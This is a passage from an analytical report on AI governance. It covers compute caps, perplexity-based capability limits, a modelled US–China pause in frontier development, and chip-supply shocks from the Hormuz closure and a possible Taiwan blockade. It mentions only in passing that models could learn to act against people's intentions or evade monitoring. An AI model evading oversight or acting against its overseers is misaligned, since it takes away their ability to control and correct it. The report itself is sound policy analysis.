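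Limits on operations and limits on hardware block different research. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's memory across many chips, used almost no operations but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A quarter of the 36 improvements used a negligible number of operations, often because they compute the same result more efficiently, so nobody had to train a model to check them.

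Barnett then counted how many of the improvements could have been developed under various caps. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting each project to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the discovery of better methods, and that export controls wouldn't either.

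The estimate could be too low or too high. Researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so more than half of the improvements might have survived. But the original papers leave out failed attempts, and often leave out later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model, so the share might also have been less than half. Barnett also had no data on reinforcement learning or on methods that companies keep secret.

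A fixed cap might become more restrictive over time. Among improvements that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But researchers had more chips every year, and they may have used more compute because it was available rather than because their ideas required it. Forecasting the effect of a cap requires an estimate of what they could have achieved with less compute, which the trend doesn't provide.

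### Gains that grow with scale

Counting improvements also treats them as equally valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the compute-equivalent gain of each one. A new method that matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10. An earlier study had estimated the combined gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000.

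Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the switch from an LSTM (the older type of network that Transformers replaced), reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

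Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of a typical notable model in 2023, they reach an estimate of 3,360, made up as follows.

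| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text ("Chinchilla" scaling) | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else measured | 2.6 | 12% |

The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling both help more in larger models, and together they account for 88% of the measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, which seems to contradict Barnett's finding.

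The largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. The figure of 352 is also sensitive to how well anyone could have tuned a large LSTM. They report that the two changes would still account for most of the gains if the measured difference in scaling were off by a quarter.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for the same distinction by training small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expected some methods to help at any scale and others to help only in large models.

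| Method | Expected to help | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | at any scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | at any scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | at any scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | in large models | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | in large models | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Both attention methods had gains below 1 in the smaller model, meaning they wasted compute, and gains of nearly 1 in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. They conclude that progress would continue even if the world's compute stopped growing, because some methods help small models too. However, the combined gain from those methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which casts some doubt on the claim that they work equally well at every scale. Two model sizes are too few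 to tell whether that decline would continue.

### Cheap to discover, valuable at scale

Barnett estimated how much compute it takes to discover methods, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much those methods help when training a large model. A method can take little compute to discover and still help mainly at large scale. For example, a hypothetical method's gain might be (C/10^19)^(1/4), where C is the compute of the training run, so the gain would grow tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

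| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.3 |
| 10^19 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 3.2 |
| 10^23 | 10 |
| 10^25 | 32 |

If a lab may use up to 10^21 FLOP for experiments, it will find that the method cuts the compute needed by two-thirds. It will adopt the method and, despite the cap, get the full gain of 32 in a final run of 10^25 FLOP. If the law instead limits the final run to 10^21 FLOP, the lab will know about the method but get a gain of only 3.2. If experiments may use only 10^17 FLOP, the method will appear to triple the compute needed, and the lab will probably abandon it.

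The Transformer resembles the first case. The experiments in its original paper would have fallen well under Barnett's caps, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the results that the design was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its rivals. Chinchilla scaling is closer to the last case. Developers had been following an earlier recipe that was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models, and the researchers who corrected it tested their answer on a model nearly 50 times the size of GPT-2. A cap at GPT-2's compute would therefore have allowed the Transformer, which brought 72% of the gains, and probably blocked Chinchilla scaling, which brought 16%. When advances are weighted by the gains they brought, the cap looks even weaker than it does in Barnett's count.

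A cap on final training runs looks stronger if Gundlach and colleagues are right that software efficiency depends on the size of the run. The cap would then also remove some of the benefit of methods that everyone already knows. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this effect because they multiply training compute by an efficiency that is the same for runs of every size. With the invented method, lowering the largest run from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP cuts compute by a factor of 100 and efficiency by a factor of 3.2.

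Developers held below a fixed compute threshold may progress more slowly than the threefold yearly fall in compute requirements suggests. That rate comes from a period when training runs were growing fast, so part of it may be an effect of scale. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains the same type of model every year and only adds compute, yet its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM.

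For very small models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods gave a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over the 11 years to 2023, or about 1.3-fold a year. If methods improved that slowly for models held at 10^25 FLOP, matching today's 10^26 FLOP model would take eight and a half years instead of 25 months. The actual time is probably between the two, since the slower rate comes from models a billion times smaller and leaves out reasoning. A legislator choosing a threshold today would still want to know which estimate is closer.

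### Limiting capability instead of compute

Better methods let developers do more within any compute limit. A limit on capability would avoid this problem if someone could measure capability well enough. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future* that there be evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

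The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made the case for it eight days earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

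log-perplexity = −(average of ln p).

Lower scores are better, and a score of 0.69 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he suggests that developers commit to a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

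The limit could start to bind soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the recent pace, it would fall from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old pace.

### Kaplan's objections

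Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also points out that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly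 below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and little else until the models of 2026.

Kaplan also objects that developers could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can be arbitrarily capable. Perplexities are hard to compare even when nobody manipulates them. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity per token. If a model's total log-loss on a word is 1.5, the average is 0.75 with two tokens and 0.5 with three. Measuring loss per character would correct for this difference but wouldn't prevent deliberate manipulation.

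The last objection is that developers whose pretraining was limited would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models learn to act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also argues that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways of training (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as one measure and also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

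### Forecasting under a perplexity limit

A compute model can't say directly what such a limit would do, because the limit doesn't fix compute. A developer could keep adding chips, as long as it used them for something other than a better pretrained model. The forecast needs an equation with perplexity in the place of compute:

capability = a + b × (fall in log-perplexity) + c × (years).

Once the limit binds, the b term stops growing and capability rises by c points a year. Ivanov estimated c from 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without improvement in perplexity.

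Applying these shares to Epoch AI's trend line for all frontier models gives a rough forecast of capabilities under a limit. Extending the line from 170 at the start of 2027 gives a baseline of 198 for the start of 2029. If a limit bound every developer from the first day of 2027, the 2029 forecast would be about 185, which is 13 below the baseline. The ends of Ivanov's interval give reductions of 7 and 18.

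Ivanov doubts, with good reason, that the result would carry over to the leading companies' models under a real limit. The developers in the data could improve pretraining whenever they liked. Under a limit, they would move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, and c would probably rise, at least at first. It might later fall if reinforcement learning can improve the same pretrained model only so far. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures on how companies divide their compute, which would help to detect a shift to reinforcement learning.

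Forecasters also need to estimate when the limit will end. Under Pachocki's proposal, that date depends on progress in monitoring AI, which no compute model or capability trend predicts. If reaching the monitoring milestone took a year, developers could develop better pretraining methods in the meantime and use them all as soon as the limit rose. They would then quickly regain some of the 13 points, and a forecast that assumed a permanent limit would overstate its effect in 2029.

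## A US–China pause in frontier development

When a limit on AI development ends, developers can use all the chips and methods they accumulated while it was in force. The longer the limit lasts, the more this matters. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a pause of about five years. The scenario describes what the project thinks the United States and China should do. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

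In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if companies continued at full speed, but the US and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the terms. The governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies continue to train and sell models there, up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, the governments stop raising the ceiling. They use these AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and restart development around 2040.

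Compute keeps growing throughout. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes growth rates from the plan's supplementary material that amount to 5x a year from 2030 to 2033 and 1.3x to 2x a year from 2034 to 2040. By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much AI compute as in 2030. The governments hold capability back mainly by restricting which new methods companies may use.

### Catching up with a halted leader

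A US–China pause can last only while each country would have time to respond if the other secretly resumed development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time they would have and how that changes during a pause.

The leader's capability, F, is 0 at the Automated Coder milestone and 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It rises at the speed

pace = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε.

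Here φ (phi) is research productivity, which rises tenfold between the two milestones because better AI helps more with research. The exponent ε (epsilon) is 1/2, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months and so quadruples every year, which means that at any given level of capability, the pace of research doubles each year.

The follower has two sources of progress:

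follower's pace = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The follower's own research follows the same equation as the leader's but progresses much more slowly. The second term, diffusion, is what the follower learns from the leader, for example by distilling its models or copying its algorithms. With δ at 10.6% a month, diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month.

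If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the follower gets closer. Once half the gap has closed, diffusion adds only half as much capability a month as it did at first, and just before the follower catches up it adds almost nothing. This is why a follower that is six months behind can take 12 months to catch a halted leader.

But both of those figures are inputs to the model. The AI Futures Project had estimated that China was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Gan set the follower's research speed and δ to match those estimates, which implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. That share depends heavily on the size of the lead. In a simpler version with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up implies a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

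| Number | Origin |
|---|---|
| Six-month lag, 12 months to catch a halted leader | Judgements by the AI Futures Project (Gan uses the middle of its four-to-eight-month range) |
| 18 months from Automated Coder to top-expert AI at full speed, with a 75% risk of catastrophe | The AI Futures Project's worked example |
| ε = 1/2, compute doubling every six months, tenfold rise in φ | Gan's assumptions |
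| 36-month pause, national payoffs, cost of monitoring | Gan's assumptions |
| 81% diffusion share, all later catch-up times, the date when cooperation fails | Results of the model |

### Less time to respond

Suppose both countries keep to the pause for two years while chip production continues. The capability gap stays the same, but each country ends up with 16 times as much compute. A secret programme in the follower country would then start with research four times as fast as before, and would catch up with the leader, which is still paused, in 5.74 months instead of 12. The time falls by about half rather than three-quarters because diffusion is no faster than before.

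Gan then works out how long both governments would find it worthwhile to comply. In the example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. Inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, so their chance of finding it within a response time of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating no longer has a higher expected payoff than complying once mw reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, where 2.2 and 1.5 are the gains over a race from successful cheating and from a mutual pause.

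Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. The deal adds only 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above 0.0556. Deterring a secret programme therefore requires a response time of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed for deterrence would reduce each country's payoff by more than the deal adds.

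If monitoring costs half as much, a response time of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation lasts to month 31.8. After that, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the deal is not worth signing.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The standard of deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors have only a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A government that wanted a 90% chance would need six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, that is more than three times what either country would pay for.

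### What happens when a pause ends

Progress after a pause may be unusually fast because chips and methods accumulate during it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. It compares two simple models of what happens when labs resume.

For example, a two-year pause might begin when the frontier scores 200 and is rising by 12 points a year. In the first model, progress resumes at the old rate after the pause, so every later milestone arrives two years late. The frontier still scores 200 when the pause ends and reaches 212 a year later, instead of the 236 it would have reached without the pause.

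In the second model, the pause holds the frontier at a score of 200 for two years, but two years' progress then arrives all at once. The frontier jumps to 224 as soon as the pause ends and reaches 236 a year later, the same scores it would have had at those times without a pause.

AI Impacts expects an outcome between the two. Labs learn by building successively larger models, so a huge training run goes better if the lab did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A paused lab also misses out on revenue, investment and better AI tools for its researchers. A full catch-up is therefore unlikely. How close a lab gets depends partly on how much weaker a model would be if a lab trained it with a future budget but today's methods, which is a question about compute and software efficiency.

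In the mixed case of the toy equation, where compute growth and better methods each add 6 points a year, a two-year pause in training also has four possible outcomes, depending on its details.

| What continues during the pause | Score soon after the restart | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research on methods | 224 | 0 |
| Chip production only | 212 | 12 |
| Research on methods only | 212 | 12 |
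| Neither | 200 | 24 |

The first row is AI Impacts' catch-up model and the last is its resumption model. Plan A is closest to the second row, since chip production continues while governments restrict new methods. The third row's figure is probably too high, because research on methods also needs chips. People could call any of these policies "a two-year pause", and a trend fit gives 224 for each of them.

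### Pausing training without pausing chips

Chip production also affects whether a deal lasts until its planned end. Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year, but in Plan A it grows by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 a year during the pause. Over five years, compute grows about a thousandfold at Gan's rate and tenfold at the middle of Plan A's range.

Re-solving Gan's follower equation with slower compute growth and everything else unchanged gives the following times for a secret programme to catch the frozen leader.

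| Compute growth during the pause | Programme starts at once | After 24 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year (Gan) | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 1.1 months |
| 1.6-fold a year (middle of Plan A's range) | 13.9 months | 11.0 months | 7.3 months |
| None | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | 15.1 months |

In the middle case, the response time stays above the required 6.89 months for all five years, though only just. At the top of Plan A's range, where compute doubles every year, it would fall below 6.89 months after about three and a half years. If chip production stops, the response time doesn't shrink. Month 18.9 is a poor guide to Plan A because it is based on much faster compute growth than the plan allows.

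### A stronger follower

At the same date and level of capability, the follower in Gan's model does its own research at 13% of the leader's pace, which the leader could match with 1.7% of its compute. China has much more than 1.7% of American compute. On the estimates used earlier for export controls, the United States had about 8.7 times as much AI compute as China at the end of 2025. By Gan's equation, a country with China's compute would do research at 34% of the American pace.

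Gan also tried stronger followers, keeping the six-month lag. Cooperation lasts to month 8.0 if the follower's research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, but only to month 2.5 at 42%. At 34%, it would last to about month 5. If compute grew 1.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, cooperation with the same follower could last to about month 23, less than half of a five-year pause. If compute didn't grow, the follower would always need about ten months to catch up, and the deal would pass Gan's test throughout.

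The 34% may be too high, since Chinese developers may get less out of each chip. But it is hard to reconcile with the judgement that China would need a year to catch up if the United States halted frontier development. Gan's calibration depends on that judgement.

Plan A would also probably bring the two countries close to equal before the pause began. Gan's example freezes the leader at the Automated Coder, with the follower behind it. Under Plan A, the pause comes at the level of top human experts, after years in which both countries have published their research and raised a common ceiling.

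If the two sides are equal, a secret programme takes the lead immediately, so how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation in Gan's example lasts until month 12.4. If it is six months, the deal never starts. These dates also assume fourfold compute growth, so they would be later under Plan A.

Gan's example treats any secret programme that overtakes the frozen leader as a success, which may make the deal look more fragile than it is. If the leader waits out the 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. Cheating is therefore as tempting as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps militarily.

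### Why Plan A keeps building chips

Forethought accepts the case for slowing AI down but objects to accumulating so much compute, which it compares to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed, companies could use all those chips to develop better AI, which would then speed up the research.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes this process about five times as fast. Forethought uses that figure to calculate that a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Gan's ε of 1/2 implies a smaller effect, with ten times the compute making the process about 3.2 times as fast. The same takeoff would then last about five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040.

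These times are probably too short. A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that some experiments take a fixed time, so a lab that has to wait a week for a result can't shorten the wait with more chips. But even if takeoff lasted a few months, governments would have much less time to respond than if they had stopped chip production.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them in response to cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because the other country would destroy its data centres in return, and both economies would by then depend heavily on AI. The government would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories to prevent rebuilding.

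Forethought leans towards the opposite policy, which is to stop building chips and factories and let capability rise slowly through better methods. A government that started this way could add chips later if it needed them, whereas one that started with Plan A would have to destroy valuable chips to change course. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that restricting the supply of compute could buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

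One of the two main arguments for Plan A's approach, which Forethought itself accepts, is that it is probably safer to improve AI with more compute than with more efficient methods. With more compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, while more efficient methods might have models reason in a form that people can't read.

The other argument is that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. A reply in *Additional research for Plan A* gives this as the reason the plan expands compute while limiting algorithms. A project hidden from inspectors might have 1% of the world's chips, but it could become dangerous if everyone else's discoveries made those chips a hundred times as productive.

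Gan's model can be used to compare the two approaches, at least for a rival whose chips are declared. At the start of a pause, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth rate of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. The order reverses in a long pause. Solving the same equation for a secret programme that starts after 24 months gives a catch-up time of about 6.5 months with slower diffusion and 9.4 months with slower compute growth.

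This supports Forethought's approach for a pause of several years between two governments that know roughly how many chips the other has. It doesn't address the concern about hidden projects, which have few chips and depend mostly on other people's methods. The choice between the two policies therefore depends partly on which kind of cheating is more likely, which can't be determined from a model of compute alone.

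## Interrupted chip supply: Taiwan and the Strait of Hormuz

Under Plan A, governments would decide how many chips to make, but a war could stop production without anyone planning it. In 2026, a war in the Persian Gulf disrupted energy supplies to the Asian factories that make AI chips, and Epoch AI forecast the consequences during the fighting. There has been no war over Taiwan, where most of those factories are, so nobody can yet check forecasts of the effects of one.

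### Epoch AI's forecast in April 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) appeared on 10 April, two days after a ceasefire that was supposed to reopen the strait. It considers what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

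Before the war, about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait's closure raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan generates 30–40% of its electricity from gas, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips. A forecaster who looked only at Taiwan's dependence on gas might have expected chip output to fall.

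Epoch AI looked instead at what TSMC could afford to pay. The company used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. That would have cost about $3 billion at the average industrial price. Epoch AI put this at under 3% of TSMC's revenue, compared with an operating profit of more than 50% of revenue. If electricity cost 3% of revenue and profit was 50%, the price of electricity would have to rise about 18-fold to eliminate the profit. A 70% rise would lower the profit margin by only two percentage points. TSMC could also pass the cost on to Nvidia, which has large margins of its own.

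Taiwan and South Korea could have rationed electricity, which might have left chip factories short of power however much they could pay, but Epoch AI expected both governments to cut off other businesses first. Taiwan's government also said that a major gas-producing country had promised to meet Taiwan's needs.

The same reasoning applied to helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. The Gulf supplied about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar. By one estimate, chipmakers use 24% of the total, so the remaining supply was nearly three times what they needed. They could get enough of it if they could outbid other users and arrange the transport.

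Epoch AI thought data centres were more exposed, though not in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses. American export terminals were already running at capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't bid up the domestic price. Existing data centres in Europe and Asia would probably keep running too, because electricity for one Nvidia H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000. But a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some planned projects.

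In the Gulf, Iranian strikes had hit Amazon and Oracle data centres, and Iran had threatened Stargate UAE, a huge site under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. It was more worried about Gulf investment in AI companies, because oil and gas revenue funds it. Even so, that investment came to tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide capital spending on AI was heading for more than $1 trillion.

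### Chip output after the closure

The disruption lasted for months. A June agreement that was supposed to reopen the strait was close to collapse by 8 July (Council on Foreign Relations, *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery*). Only a dozen commodity vessels visibly passed through on one weekend in September (Tan, 2026, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*), although other tankers were sailing with their transponders off. In mid-November, traffic was still about 65% below its pre-war level (Schuler, 2026, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*). Gulf oil exports had recovered more, to 26% below their pre-war level in October, but that figure doesn't include the gas that Taiwan burns.

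The disruption therefore largely met Epoch AI's condition that it be long, and chip production kept growing. TSMC reported record earnings for the third quarter and was on course to grow its dollar revenue by 44% over the year (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). Its October sales were 59.7% higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025*).

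Chip shipments also rose, so the growth in revenue did not come only from higher prices. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

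There is less evidence about data centres. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest data centre was still doubling every seven months in June, and the big cloud companies' capital spending matched Epoch AI's earlier projection. But the record-holders are all in the United States, where Epoch AI had expected little trouble, so the record doesn't indicate how many projects developers cancelled in Europe, Asia or the Gulf.

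The forecast for chip factories looks right, because any large loss of output would have been visible in these figures. TSMC grew strongly, though it might have grown slightly faster without the war.

A trend line, which assumes that shocks have no effect, would have predicted the outcome equally well here, but Epoch AI's analysis also shows when the prediction would change. Chipmakers could outbid other users for gas and helium because they earn so much from each unit they use and because the closure removed only part of the supply. Outbidding other users would not help if a shock stopped the factories themselves.

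### What the world would lose with Taiwan

*What you need to know about AI chips*, an Epoch AI overview from November 2026, puts TSMC's share of all advanced chip fabrication at about 90%. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan. Taiwan's share of advanced fabrication is somewhat smaller than TSMC's because the company also has factories in Arizona. Huawei, which uses a separate supply chain, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, by number of chips.

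China could stop chip production by blockading Taiwan, without damaging any factories. Taiwan's gas arrives by ship, so in a full blockade TSMC could not buy more, however large its profits. TSMC also combines the processors it makes with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A blockade would stop deliveries of that memory and exports of the finished chips.

Estimates of how long it would take to replace the lost chip production vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an online forum, cites one report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

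The two estimates may measure different things, since a rival could match TSMC's best manufacturing process years before the world had enough factories to match its output. The estimates may also rest on different assumptions about what happens to TSMC's engineers. Much of the company's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that a small number of them hold. Recovery would be much faster if many of the engineers reached Arizona or Japan than if they were trapped or killed.

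AI companies might recover sooner than most chip buyers because they could outbid carmakers and phone companies for the remaining advanced capacity, just as TSMC could outbid other users for helium. So 15 years looks too pessimistic for AI chips, provided governments let chips go to the highest bidder.

### A war that forecasts leave out

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasts mostly ignore the possibility of a war over Taiwan. When forecasts do include a conflict with China, it is usually about AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, for example, China considers an invasion or a blockade only in response to America's advantage in compute. In another scenario, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

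The post argues that China may well act against Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and may do so before either government takes advanced AI seriously. It lists warning signs including specialised invasion barges, landing exercises with civilian ferries, and a reported Chinese goal of military readiness by 2027. The risk of war mattered less when many forecasters expected AI to take off in about 2027, since a war had little time to come first. Now that forecasts are later, the period when China might act overlaps with the period before AI is expected to take off.

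The post argues that forecasters can reasonably leave out such shocks if they say so and estimate how likely the shocks are. According to the post, the AI Futures Project did neither in its overall forecasts, which are supposed to take everything into account. The criticism is fair, because someone who reads "2030" as a forecast of what will happen, when it assumes there will be no war, will expect advanced AI too early.

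Existing compute models, including the AI Futures Model and the one by Whitfill and colleagues, could represent a war without new equations. To use them, a forecaster would need a separate estimate of the compute path, based on when chip shipments would stop, for how long, and how much production would continue.

### The arithmetic of a supply stop

A stop in shipments cuts the flow of new chips to zero but leaves the installed stock in place. If the stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, then after t years without shipments

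share of baseline compute = 1 / 2.5^t.

After one year, the world has 40% of the compute it would have had without the interruption. After 20 months, the shorter estimate for replacing the lost supply, it has about 22%. The share falls even though no existing chips are lost, because that baseline has grown to 4.6 times the existing stock.

The calculation assumes that growth would have been steady, that shipments stop completely on the first day, and that no chips wear out or are destroyed. The rate of 2.5 is Epoch AI's figure for growth in quarterly sales. Under steady growth, total capacity grows at the same rate as sales, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew by a similar amount, 2.6-fold, over the latest year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

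| Changed assumption | Share of baseline after 12 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 22% |
| Stock would have grown 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 14% |
| Stock would have doubled every year | 50% | 31% |
| A tenth of pre-war shipments continue | 44% | 25% |
| A tenth of installed chips fail or retire each year | 36% | 18% |
| Chips already in production ship for 16 weeks | 53% | 29% |

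The 3.3-fold rate is Epoch AI's average since 2022. Slower growth is also plausible. In June, the five largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Slower baseline growth would make the loss from a war smaller, because companies would have bought fewer chips even without the war.

The last row uses Epoch AI's production lags. Factories make a chip's processor about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and package it about 8 weeks before shipping. If the war stopped fabrication but not packaging, shipments could continue for almost four months. If it stopped both, shipments could continue for about two months, though a blockade could trap even those chips in Taiwan.

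Chip retirements have a limited effect because fast growth keeps the stock young. When installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. In a shortage, developers would probably also keep training frontier models on old chips for longer than the usual four years.

The loss persists after production resumes. If shipments restart at their pre-war level after 20 months and grow at the old rate, the stock stays 20 months behind its baseline and remains at 22% of it. To catch up, chipmakers would have to build more capacity than they had before the war.

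The formula doesn't work for the 15-year estimate. If the baseline grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be more than 900,000 times as large by then, but a lack of money and electricity would slow growth long before that.

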